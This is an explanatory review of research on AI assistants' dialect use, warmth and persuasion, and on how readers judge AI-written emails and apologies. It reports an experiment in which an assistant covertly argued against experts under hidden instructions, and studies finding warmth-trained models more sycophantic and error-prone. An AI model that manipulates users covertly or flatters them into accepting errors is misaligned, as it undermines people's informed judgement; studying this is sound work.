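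Other people objected to who was speaking. One disliked the idea of AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another said that some Black people do speak like the assistant, "but here it feels insulting". Better grammar wouldn't satisfy either of them, because their complaint is that a machine, or the company behind it, has no right to use the dialect.

One participant had nothing against Queer slang but thought it was out of place in a question-and-answer task. In a few comments, participants repeated an old prejudice against African American English. One wrote that the assistant using it didn't seem to know "how to speak proper English", but linguists regard the dialect's grammar as just as systematic as that of standard English. A company that drops the dialect because of such comments may be giving in to the prejudice.

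Basoah and colleagues conclude that African American English speakers preferred standard English mainly because the model couldn't use the dialect naturally or respectfully. Their counts only partly support this. African American English speakers called the dialect assistant disrespectful in only seven comments, compared with 26 from Queer slang speakers, who liked their sociolect assistant more. Participants most often complimented the standard-English assistant, calling it easy to understand in 78 comments and mentioning its formality in 58. Some people may have been too polite to say they felt mocked, but many seem to have wanted a clear, professional tool. Most also used language models regularly, and in 19 comments participants said the standard-English assistant sounded like a normal AI.

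### Faults in the imitation

The wording of the suggestions is another reason to blame the imitation. The answer to the question about the colour of the woman's watch began "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be…". Habitual "be" describes something recurrent, so it hardly suits a one-off fact, and a fluent speaker might well have noticed the mismatch.

The check on authenticity was also weak. Five people from any background chose which dialect they associated with each phrase, and a phrase passed if at least four picked the intended one. This tests whether a phrase is recognisable, not whether anyone would say it, and a stereotyped phrase could pass more easily than a natural one.

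The African American English versions also often sounded less certain. "I'm fairly certain" became "kinda certain", and "I believe it's" became "think it's". Basoah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on "I believe it's" 64 per cent of the time and on "I think it's" 44 per cent. The small drop in reliance may therefore reflect the less certain wording as much as the dialect. The Queer slang versions kept the expressions of confidence word for word, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the slang.

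The exclusions might have made the ratings look better. Basoah and colleagues left out people who said that the assistant only "sometimes" sounded like a speaker of African American English, and some of them may have said so because they found its language unconvincing. Others may have given that answer because the phrases were too mild, so it is hard to say how much the exclusions affected the ratings.

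In a fair test, speakers of the dialect would write the suggestions, and both versions would express equal certainty. Even if people preferred the dialect suggestions, they might not want them everywhere. When Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven uses of AI, most answers favoured either standard English throughout or an option to switch. People preferred standard English for completing emails, but were more open to automatic dialect matching in text messages. A text message is sent as the user's own words, so the objection that a machine is imitating someone else's way of speaking is weaker there.

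### Understanding a dialect without speaking it

An assistant can understand a dialect without replying in it. If a British shopper asks for red pants, the assistant should know the shopper means underwear, whatever kind of English it replies in. For users whom technology has long misunderstood, being understood may matter more than getting replies in their own dialect.

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for generating conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian English. For each feature in a standard database of dialect grammar, linguists and other native speakers judged how common it was among users and whether a model should produce it. They rejected up to 90 per cent of the features for use in replies, depending on the dialect. All of them said, for example, that people often use "like"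 as a filler but a model shouldn't.

Separate groups of native speakers then compared two versions of the assistant's replies in six of the varieties. One version had the grammar that users might use, and the other was limited to features judged suitable for a model. On average, the speakers preferred the restrained version in 80.65 per cent of pairs and the fuller version in 4.23 per cent, with no preference in the rest. They preferred the restrained version in 99 per cent of the Irish pairs but only 53 per cent of the Indian ones, where most of the remaining pairs were ties.

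A restrained Irish reply can still use British-style spelling and call a linen closet a "hot press". The same restraint may not work as well for African American English, which was not among the nine varieties. It has no separate national spelling, and much of what sets it apart is grammar, so a reply without most of that grammar might be hard to tell from standard English. Many users may want that from an assistant, but it would disappoint those who liked hearing the dialect.

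Oh and colleagues also tested whether 17 models could name the dialect of a conversation, and the best scored only about 70 per cent. They treat failure to name the dialect as an early sign of misunderstanding. But a model may understand a request without knowing where its author comes from, just as a person can follow a Canadian's email without recognising it as Canadian.

### Training a model to match the user

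An assistant that does match its user needs a sense of proportion. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far replies move towards the user's dialect with a convergence ratio:

CR = (R<sub>dialect</sub> − R<sub>standard</sub>) / (U<sub>dialect</sub> − U<sub>standard</sub>)

U is the share of possible places in the user's request where dialect features appear, and R is the same share for the reply. The subscripts refer to the dialect and standard English versions of the same request. If the user uses dialect features in 80 per cent of the possible places and the model does so in 10 per cent, with none in the standard versions, the ratio is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do. Phrases the model copies from the request don't count.

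In five publicly available chatbots, the ratio for African American English was at most 0.009. For British spelling, which was measured slightly differently, it was 0.089 to 0.207. Current assistants thus hardly ever use African American English by default. But when asked, the open model OLMo-2-7B could still produce the dialect's features at 57 per cent of their natural rate after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two replies.

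To teach a model to match its user, Kou and colleagues trained it on three kinds of comparison, which they call calibrated accommodation pairs:

- For a dialect user, a reply with about as much dialect as the request beats one in standard English.
- For the same user, that reply also beats one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a standard-English user, a standard reply beats one full of dialect.

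Training OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, on the calibrated pairs raised the ratio by 0.173 on dialect features that the training had not covered, and caused no detectable increase in dialect for standard-English users. Training that only rewarded dialect over standard English raised the ratio by 0.201, but the model's replies in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, had more than ten times as much dialect as the user's request. With the calibrated pairs, they had 0.79 times as much.

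The method failed three of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set in advance. For African American English, the replies had only 17 per cent as much dialect as the requests. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the ratio rose by just 0.017. Perhaps most seriously, the small model still used some dialect after the instruction "Please answer in Standard English." That fault would stop users from switching, an option many of Sandoval's respondents wanted, though Kou and colleagues didn't ask any speakers to rate the replies.

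## Warm, casual and neutral assistants compared

An assistant that keeps to standard English can still greet people warmly, praise their questions or mention their jobs. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether such touches change what people believe and do. In one, the plainest assistant was the most persuasive.

### Four assistants and a flood budget

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city called Harborview that plans to build automatic flood barriers. Participants read a risk assessment in which experts recommended setting money aside, which would leave less for other public services. They said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

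The assistant had instructions, hidden from participants, to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It had the same counterarguments for everyone and could not openly disagree with the experts or recommend a decision. Because the city is fictional, there was no right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than accuracy.

The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, were split about equally among four versions of the assistant. Every version answered in one sentence, explained the answer in three bullet points and encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. The differences were:

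- The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis.
- The versions with context said "Let me explain it based on your background in" and named the participant's job, field of study or hobby. They then used analogies from that field. A nurse (to invent an example) might read that an oversensitive flood sensor is like a heart monitor that keeps sounding false alarms.

Participants noticed both changes. They rated the warm versions 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.5, still above the scale's midpoint. The table shows how far participants' confidence in the experts fell, and how many who had approved the budget then rejected it.

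| Assistant | Confidence before | Confidence after | Drop | Approvers who switched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no context | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 60.3 |
| Neutral, with context | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 54.2 |
| Warm, no context | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 57.5 |
| Warm, with context | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 56.4 |

Warmth made the drop in confidence 7.5 points smaller without context and 3.8 points larger with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 11.3 points, or 11.7 after adjusting for personality, chatbot use and self-rated knowledge of AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 21.1). The interval excludes zero, but the size of the interaction is very uncertain.

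According to the paper, the two cues together restore the assistant's persuasiveness, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that each cue alone reduces it. The warm assistant with context did not differ clearly from the neutral one without it, but it also did not differ clearly from the two assistants with a single cue. Adding the second cue increased persuasiveness by about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

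Which version of the assistant people used made no detectable difference to their decisions. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 57 per cent rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5 per cent of those who had rejected it changed their minds. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to be persuaded by an AI assistant than by an expert. The experiment can't really show this, because the assistant always spoke last and nobody heard the same counterarguments from a person or read them in a leaflet.

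### Explanations, tested and untested

Participants also rated their trust in the assistant on two scales. One measured how secure, comfortable and content they felt about relying on it. The other, called "competent trust", measured whether they saw it as unbiased, honest and having integrity, so it is closer to a measure of perceived honesty than of competence. The neutral assistant without context averaged 5.09 out of 7 on this second scale and the others averaged 4.79 to 4.87, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.347). The praise and emojis had no detectable effect on how honest the assistant seemed.

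Yazan and colleagues tested whether trust could explain the effects on confidence. Accounting for trust removed almost none of warmth's effect, which suggests that warmth did not work by lowering trust. People who rated the assistant as more honest shifted further from the experts, whichever version they used. Oddly, those who felt more comfortable relying on it shifted less. But the two scales were closely correlated (about 0.77) and people filled them in after deciding, so this is weak evidence that comfort makes anyone harder to persuade.

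Answer length can't explain why context hurt only the neutral version. Context added 21 words to a typical answer of 98, but it added the same number in the warm and neutral versions. The interaction between warmth and context also remained when the analysis included length and ease of reading. The separate effects of warmth and context were no longer clear in that analysis, however, so either cue may have worked partly by making the text longer or simpler.

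The other explanations in the paper are untested:

- Praise and tailoring may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.
- Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.
- Analogies about nursing or football say nothing about flood budgets, and may have diluted the arguments.
- Personal references may have clashed with a neutral tone.

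Suspicion, emojis and dilution could each explain why one cue alone made an assistant do worse, but if any of them were the cause, the assistant with both cues should have done worst, and it didn't. A clash of styles could explain the result for the neutral assistant with context, but not why warmth alone did badly. The questionnaire also had no question about whether the assistant seemed manipulative, so the study didn't measure perceived pressure. Because the interaction is so hard to explain, someone should repeat the experiment before designers act on the result.

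### A friendly guide to the embassy

Friendliness seemed to help in a different kind of task, finding a building on a map. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, asked people in the United States to imagine arriving in a foreign capital without a phone or documents. They had eight minutes to find their embassy with directions from either a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. With the friendly version, 76 per cent picked the right building, compared with 62 per cent with the direct one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 24 percentage points.

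People were also more satisfied with the friendly conversation, scoring it 101.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9. Some items on this scale measure something close to perceived sincerity, such as whether the chatbot "genuinely wanted to get to know me", but the paper reports only the total score. Separate ratings of how helpful and how natural the chatbot was did not differ clearly.

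Both chatbots had the same route and landmarks, but their prompts differed in more than tone. The friendly one had to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused, and make sure the user understood. The other had to be "direct, brief, curt, and to the point" and could not suggest any follow-up. Some of the friendly chatbot's extra success may therefore come from better help, which a plainly worded chatbot could also give.

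A third group got written directions instead of a chatbot and did best. Derner and colleagues think that chatting takes effort that written directions don't require. But the comparison unfairly favors the written directions, because they included every hint, for example that the right church is the tallest one, while chatbot users got that hint only if they asked.

### Cheerful wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who also ran the flood experiment, tested whether warmth makes people less careful about facts in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three of the six. For the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, some participants saw the correct answer, a tigress from Champawat in India, and others saw the wrong answer, the malaria mosquito.

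The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, reworded with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, which would raise a 40 per cent chance of agreeing to about 58 per cent.

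Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people subconsciously when they are uncertain, but they did not test whether the effect is subconscious or depends on uncertainty. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may simply make people agree more. The warm chatbot's errors also did not clearly reduce the number of correct answers, possibly because many people who rejected the neutral chatbot's mistake picked another wrong option. The result is a reason for concern, but the evidence is fairly weak.

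### Why the three experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments measuring different things. In the flood experiment, warmth changed a confidence rating but not the decision to approve or reject the budget. The quiz and the map task measured effects on behaviour by which answer people chose. Neither asked for people's views both before and after the chatbot's advice, so both could have missed a small shift in opinion. A change on one measure is a poor guide to the others, as with the Queer slang assistant, which felt more present to people but did not make them rely on it more.

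Warmth could also matter more in some tasks than in others. A quiz participant who had found three different answers on three websites needed some way to choose, and the chatbot had already suggested an answer. But the flood assistant never recommended a decision. In the map task, people had to get information from the chatbot over several messages, so patience and encouragement could keep them going. The flood participants had a prepared list of questions, and the arguments were the same whatever they did.

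"Warm" also meant different things in different experiments. In the flood and quiz experiments, it mostly meant praise, enthusiasm and emojis, while in the map task it included patiently repeating the directions to someone who was lost. Developers would probably do better to copy that patience than the emojis.

### Earlier work on formal and casual chatbots

Before these studies, several researchers had asked whether a chatbot should be formal or casual. Cox (2024) ran two such experiments in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*. In one, a chatbot helping 187 people find life insurance asked for their income, credit score or medical history. When it asked for medical history, people found the formal version more competent and appropriate.

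In the other experiment, 156 people discussed flossing with a chatbot. Those who didn't floss every day gave more specific and actionable answers to the formal version. This measure is useful because it's based on what people wrote, not how they rated the chatbot. Both experiments are about health, where people may expect a professional manner, so they don't show that formality would help a chatbot that recommends films.

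Changing the register of an answer without changing its information is difficult. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Chatbots language design* by starting from real advice. Three staff members from the visitor centre in Flagstaff, Arizona, answered questions about the area through Facebook Messenger, producing about 540 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers used Biber's features to compare the answers with tourism dialogues from websites for learners of English. The dialogues had more contractions, private verbs and uses of "I" and "you", while the staff used more nouns, prepositions and adjectives before nouns.

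The researchers then rewrote the staff's answers to match the dialogues. The rewritten answers used contractions and private verbs about as often as the dialogues did, but still had more nouns. One group of participants checked that the new versions sounded natural and kept the content. Other participants saw both versions of an answer and chose which was more appropriate, which was more credible and which would give a better experience.

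The linguistic features predicted these choices better than the participant's identity or social orientation, or which staff member wrote the answer. Wording can therefore affect how credible an answer looks even when the information is the same. But participants compared finished answers side by side, which makes differences in wording easier to notice than in a real chat.

### Whether warmth changes the facts

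All these experiments fixed the main content in advance, so they can't show whether a warm model makes more mistakes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, and tested the warm models and the originals on questions with known answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation,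 and 4.9 on trivia.

The gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals' grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney."

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which points to warmth as the cause of the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest scored slightly lower. This suggests that they had not become less capable overall, and a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

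Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This is closer than training to what happens when someone asks an assistant to be friendlier. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be less affected.

One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns a warm style may also learn this habit. The training replies were supposed to keep their original meaning, so the models probably did not learn the errors from the examples. If the quiz result also holds up, a model trained this way would make more mistakes and its users would be more likely to accept them.

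### Teaching warmth with difficult users

The problem may lie in the conversations that developers use to teach warmth. In most supportive conversations, the assistant is kind and also does what the user wants, so a model can learn to link the two. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) tried training data in which the users are blunt, sceptical and hard to please, but the assistant is meant to stay warm.

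The study measured how often four small open models complied with harmful requests before and after extra training on different sets of conversations. The table gives the percentage of 300 requests that each model did not refuse.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary empathetic conversations | Conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 88.3 | 43.3 |
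| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7 | 59.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3 | 89.7 | 51.3 |

These sets came from different sources, so they differed in more than how the users behaved. For a fairer comparison, Cheung and Yang rewrote one collection of chats in several ways. When they made only the users disagreeable, the models largely regained their safety but showed little or no consistent gain in warmth. When they also rewrote the assistant's replies to be warm and calming, all four models became warmer and safer than without extra training.

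The improvement over ordinary warmth training was less certain. After correction for the number of comparisons, it was statistically significant for one model on the main set of harmful requests and for two models on a second set. The scoring was also crude. A program looked for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that apologised and then complied could count as safe. The paper's example of a "warm refusal" is kinder than a plain refusal but barely refuses. Asked for torture methods, the model says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if the user explains.

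The warmth score came from GPT-2, an early language model, not from human raters. It measured whether GPT-2 assigned a reply a higher probability after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". A reply could score well on this and still strike a reader as insincere.

The method is a promising but incomplete answer to Ibrahim and colleagues, because refusing harmful requests is different from getting facts right. The only factual check was a general-knowledge test, on which the four models scored 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points lower than they did without extra training. The paper gives no scores on that test for ordinary warmth training, so it is unclear whether disagreeable users made the loss smaller. The next step is to test these models on the questions about medicine and misconceptions, including some from sad users who believe a wrong answer.

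## A manager's congratulatory email written with AI

Unlike an AI assistant's reply in a chat, an email from a manager carries a person's name, so its readers also judge that person. *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (*International Journal of Business Communication*, 2025), by business communication researchers Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, tested how AI help affects that judgment.

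### The eight scenarios

The participants were 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States who spent at least half their working time on a computer. Each saw one email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, describes eight scenarios that differed in two ways:

- The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor.
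- The AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt.

Some participants saw the prompt and others did not. The eight scenarios probably combine the two senders with four kinds of AI help: low, medium, high with the prompt visible, and high with the prompt hidden. Seeing a prompt such as "Congratulate the team on hitting its targets" (an invented example) could help or hurt the manager, because it shows that the manager thought of congratulating the team but also how little the manager wrote.

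According to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon and Coman highlighted the words that came from AI, so participants didn't have to guess. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each statement about a supervisor's email. The sincerity and professionalism figures come from the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, and the authorship figures come from Dolan.

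| Statement | Low assistance | High assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is sincere | 83 | 40 to 52 |
| The message is professional | 95 | 69 to 73 |
| The supervisor is the author | 93 | 25 (prompt hidden) |

Supervisors who relied heavily on AI also came across as less caring and less confident. But participants rated their messages as no less effective, and sometimes slightly more effective.

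Cardon and Coman describe a tension between the quality of the message and the impression it gives of its sender. The effectiveness ratings support this better than the professionalism ratings, which fell by 22 to 26 percentage points. Sincerity ratings fell further, by 31 to 43 points. About seven in ten people still called the heavily assisted message professional, while about half or fewer called its sender sincere.

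Cardon says there is almost no penalty for a little AI editing. The scenarios can't test this directly because they ranged from low to high assistance and included no email written entirely by a person. Still, ratings of 83 and 95 per cent make a large penalty unlikely. The participants also saw different versions of the message, so the wording may explain some of the differences in the ratings.

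### Why an effective message can make its sender look insincere

Readers can judge an email's clarity from its words alone, but to judge the sender's sincerity they have to work out what the sender feels. An email written with AI gives them little evidence of that, because a delighted manager and an indifferent one could type the same prompt and get the same cheerful message.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this explanation in two studies with 399 people. In the first, participants read an apology or an accusation from a friend called John, with or without a note that AI had helped to write it. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers then calculated how strongly the message pointed to a warm sender:

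V = W / (W + C)

W is the rating for a warm person and C is the rating for a cold one. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose a reader gives a handwritten note of congratulation an 8 for a warm person and a 4 for a cold one. The score is 8/12 = 0.67. If the reader learns that AI helped and changes the ratings to 7 and 6, the score falls to 7/13 = 0.54, which is hardly any evidence of warmth.

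When the note about AI was included, readers took the apology as weaker evidence that the sender was warm and the accusation as weaker evidence that the sender was cold. In the second study, the note lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for bragging and blaming. AI help therefore does more harm when the message would otherwise have made the sender look kind, as congratulations normally would.

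Some of Cardon and Coman's participants reacted more harshly than this explanation predicts. They called the use of AI "lazy" or "dishonest", treating it as evidence against the manager. One participant, quoted in HR Reporter's *Using AI for internal communications?*, questioned the manager's competence, wondering why anyone who needed AI for such a message was "my manager at all". Coman distinguishes trust that a manager can do the job from trust that the manager cares, and a short email of praise written with AI can apparently damage both.

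Effort matters because people treat it as a sign of caring. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants saw people who gave a task to AI as caring less about the task and what it represented, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. They were far less critical of using AI for a dinner recipe.

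### Judging one's own use of AI

Participants who imagined sending the email themselves gave similar ratings at low, medium and high levels of assistance. Cardon's explanation is that people assume they would read their own email through and make sure it sounded like them, but imagine that a manager who uses AI didn't want to take the time.

This is plausible, since people know whether they mean their own congratulations but have to guess about the boss. But the other sender was always a supervisor, so the comparison between oneself and someone else is also a comparison between ranks. Employees may expect more personal effort from a boss than from a colleague. Testing an email from a colleague of equal rank would help separate these explanations.

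People do not always judge their own AI use more leniently than other people's. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes two studies led by Zoe Purcell. In the second, 765 American adults found AI use slightly more acceptable in others than in themselves. They also rated their own likelihood of using AI communication tools at 40 out of 100, and other people's at 71. The data come from 2021 and 2022, and "others" could have meant anyone, including friends and strangers.

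Even when AI assistance was high, most of Cardon and Coman's participants said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for the congratulatory email. Many of them must have accepted the practice while doubting the supervisor's sincerity.

### How far the result applies

The managers in the experiment were imaginary, and participants saw only one email. Real employees know whether their boss usually notices good work, so they might forgive an AI email from a manager who thanked everyone in person the day before, but not from one who sends an AI email every Friday.

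The highlighting also drew attention to the use of AI, which emails rarely reveal. According to *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026), recipients who don't know how a message was written tend to assume that a person wrote it. The experiment therefore estimates the disclosure penalty for a manager whose use of AI is obvious, not the effect of AI on the average work email.

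The type of message probably matters a lot too. Praise is supposed to show that the manager noticed and cared, and a reader may feel that praise written with AI doesn't show this. Many participants said that AI was more suitable for factual updates and routine reminders, but the experiment didn't include such messages for them to rate.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing* (2024), found a smaller effect. The researchers showed 887 working adults three types of AI-generated message and told some of them about the AI's role. Disclosure lowered ratings of sincerity and caring only slightly, and only in some conditions. The fall from 83 per cent to about half is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of disclosure.

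### AI-assisted and AI-written emails

Even with high assistance, Cardon and Coman's manager still supplied a prompt. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, separated a person who gets help from a person who contributes nothing. Their 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, from someone called JT. They then learned one of three things about its author:

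- JT wrote the text without AI.
- JT wrote part of it and used AI to "refine and present their thoughts".
- AI wrote all of it, with no assistance or oversight from JT.

Participants rated JT's trustworthiness on five items, including honesty and sincerity. On a separate scale, they rated JT's authenticity, such as whether JT seemed to stand by personal beliefs. They also said how likely they would be to use the information in forming their own opinion, which measures intention rather than actual reliance. All averages below are out of 7.

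| Rating | JT alone | JT with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Trustworthiness, post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Authenticity, email | 5.59 | 5.39 | 4.12 |
| Authenticity, post | 5.75 | 5.20 | 4.36 |
| Would use information, email | 5.55 | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Would use information, post | 5.20 | 4.74 | 4.30 |

AI help made no clear difference to trust in the work email (p = 0.715), but it lowered trust in the social media post by about 0.8 points. Authenticity was somewhat lower with AI help when the analysis combined the two media. A message that AI wrote alone scored much worse on all three measures.

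The email was also professional in style, while the post was informal. Sahebi and colleagues varied the style so that each text would look natural, but as a result the experiment can't show whether readers object to AI help on social media or to AI help with casual writing.

The contrast with the congratulatory email makes sense. An argument for remote work can be JT's own even if AI tidied the sentences, which is how the AI-assisted version was described. With praise, readers may care about who took the trouble to write it. The AI-only version is also more extreme than most office use, since a manager who types a prompt and reads the result has at least overseen the message.

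Some participants missed the information about authorship. When asked who had written the text, 22 per cent of people in the AI-only group and 18 per cent in the AI-assisted group answered wrongly, compared with 4 per cent in the human group. Most of the people in the two AI groups who answered wrongly thought a person had written the whole text. Sahebi and colleagues excluded everyone who answered wrongly, but the main results were the same when they were included.

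Participants thought it important to disclose AI use (5.40 out of 7). They expected a disclosure of AI help to have little effect on their view of a text (an average of 4.17, where 4 was neutral). Sahebi and colleagues call the mismatch between this expectation and the lower ratings a "disclosure paradox". But the question was about AI that helps someone write, and the participants' prediction was about right for trust in a work email. The paradox is clearer for social media posts.

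Light AI editing may still make a work email less persuasive when it is disclosed. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen showed 232 professionals emails in which one employee advised another. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Before and after reading, all participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the recipient would follow the advice. Estimates moved about 7 points less towards following it among those who saw the label.

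The sender and the argument mattered more. A reliable sender added about 21 points and a strong argument about 19, and the label did not clearly weaken either effect. However, participants were predicting what another employee would do, and they might have expected that person to dislike AI more than they did themselves.

### Friendlier and tougher messages to a repair shop

A manager might hope to make up for using AI by asking it for a warmer tone. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) tested how changes of tone affect a message, but not whether they offset the effect of disclosing AI use. In two experiments, 1,532 people in the United Kingdom imagined haggling over a bicycle repair and wrote one sentence to the shop. An assistant then advised them to sound friendlier to make a good impression, or to sound more assertive to get a better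 offer.

The assistant only gave advice, so participants did any rewriting themselves. It ran on a small program that classified the tone of each message. In data from 2023, 57 to 58 per cent of participants whose advice took the tone of their own message into account chose to revise, compared with 36 to 40 per cent of those who got the same kind of advice at random.

Another 408 people took the role of the shop and rated messages from before and after revision on nine-point scales, without knowing that an assistant had been involved. Friendlier revisions raised their willingness to work with the customer again from about 3.8 to 4.6 or 4.7. Adapting the advice to the original message made no difference.

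The assertive revisions backfired, reducing willingness to make concessions from 5.2 to 4.7 when the advice was adapted to the message and to 4.2 when it was random. In earlier research, anger had won concessions because it signalled toughness. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest anger may have failed here because participants had no real business to lose, and so had little reason to take the toughness seriously.

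The revisions sometimes changed more than tone. One customer was "a bit happy" and wanted the same warranty, but the revised message added a threat to go elsewhere. Another revision kept the customer's request for £15 off and added only thanks and appreciation. Readers may therefore have reacted badly to assertive messages partly because of the threats, as reactance theory would predict, but the experiment did not measure perceived pressure or sincerity.

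It also doesn't show that friendly revisions get customers a discount. The main analysis compared concessions only for the assertive revisions and impressions of the customer only for the friendly ones, and a shop might like a customer without lowering its price.

### Apology, sympathy or plain facts in a crisis

In a 2025 experiment, Ayman Alhammad, Christopher Etheridge and Cameron Piercy varied the tone and stated author of a news release about the fictional Chunky Chocolate Company. An employee had tampered with the company's chocolate, and some customers had fallen ill. The participants, 447 journalism and communication students, read a release that apologised, expressed sympathy or simply gave information. Its stated author was either a spokesperson, Chris Smith, or an AI system.

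Alhammad had in fact written every release, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*. The average ratings, out of 7, are from Dolan's (2025) *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*.

| Rating | Chris Smith | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author's credibility | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Message's credibility | 4.82 | 4.38 |
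| Company's reputation | 4.84 | 4.49 |

The students recognised the differences in tone, but tone had no clear effect on any of these ratings. An apology or expression of sympathy therefore did not make up for known AI authorship, even though the AI label lowered ratings by only 0.29 to 0.44 points, which a modest benefit could have offset. Customers who had actually been ill might have cared more about an apology than students reading about an invented company.

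The label also lowered the credibility of the message itself, although the words were the same. Readers therefore don't always separate their opinion of a message from their doubts about its sender. Learning that AI wrote a text may hurt its credibility more than its perceived effectiveness or polish, since whether readers believe a company's account depends partly on who vouches for it.

Piercy argues that the public wants a person to hold responsible. The AI releases named no such person, which may explain part of their penalty. A release from Chris Smith that disclosed some AI help might have done better, as JT's assisted email did.

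## Apologies and other personal messages written by AI

When a friend apologises for cancelling dinner, the apology means little unless the friend is sorry. Someone who learns that AI wrote it may therefore feel more let down than they would by an AI-written work email. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar measured this penalty for disclosed AI use in two experiments, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. They also tested how people judge such messages when nobody mentions AI, as is usual in daily life.

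### An email from Alex

In the first experiment, 647 adults in the United States each imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. In one scenario, Alex was a close friend with a broken leg, thanking the participant for a month of meals and errands. In the others, Alex was a stranger applying to be the family's nanny, a stranger applying for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague giving feedback on a project proposal. ChatGPT had written all four emails, which were about 230 words long. After reading one, participants went into one of four conditions:

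- No information: they learned nothing about how Alex had produced the email.
- Human: they learned that Alex had written it "word by word" without a chatbot.
- AI: they learned that a chatbot had generated the whole email and Alex had changed nothing.
- Uncertain: they learned that either of these could be true.

They then rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincere, authentic, friendly and intelligent. Zhu and Molnar rescaled the ratings so that 0 is the average for the scenario and 1 is one standard deviation above it, then averaged the ten traits.

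| Condition | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.43 |
| Human | 0.39 |
| Uncertain | 0.13 |
| AI | −0.94 |

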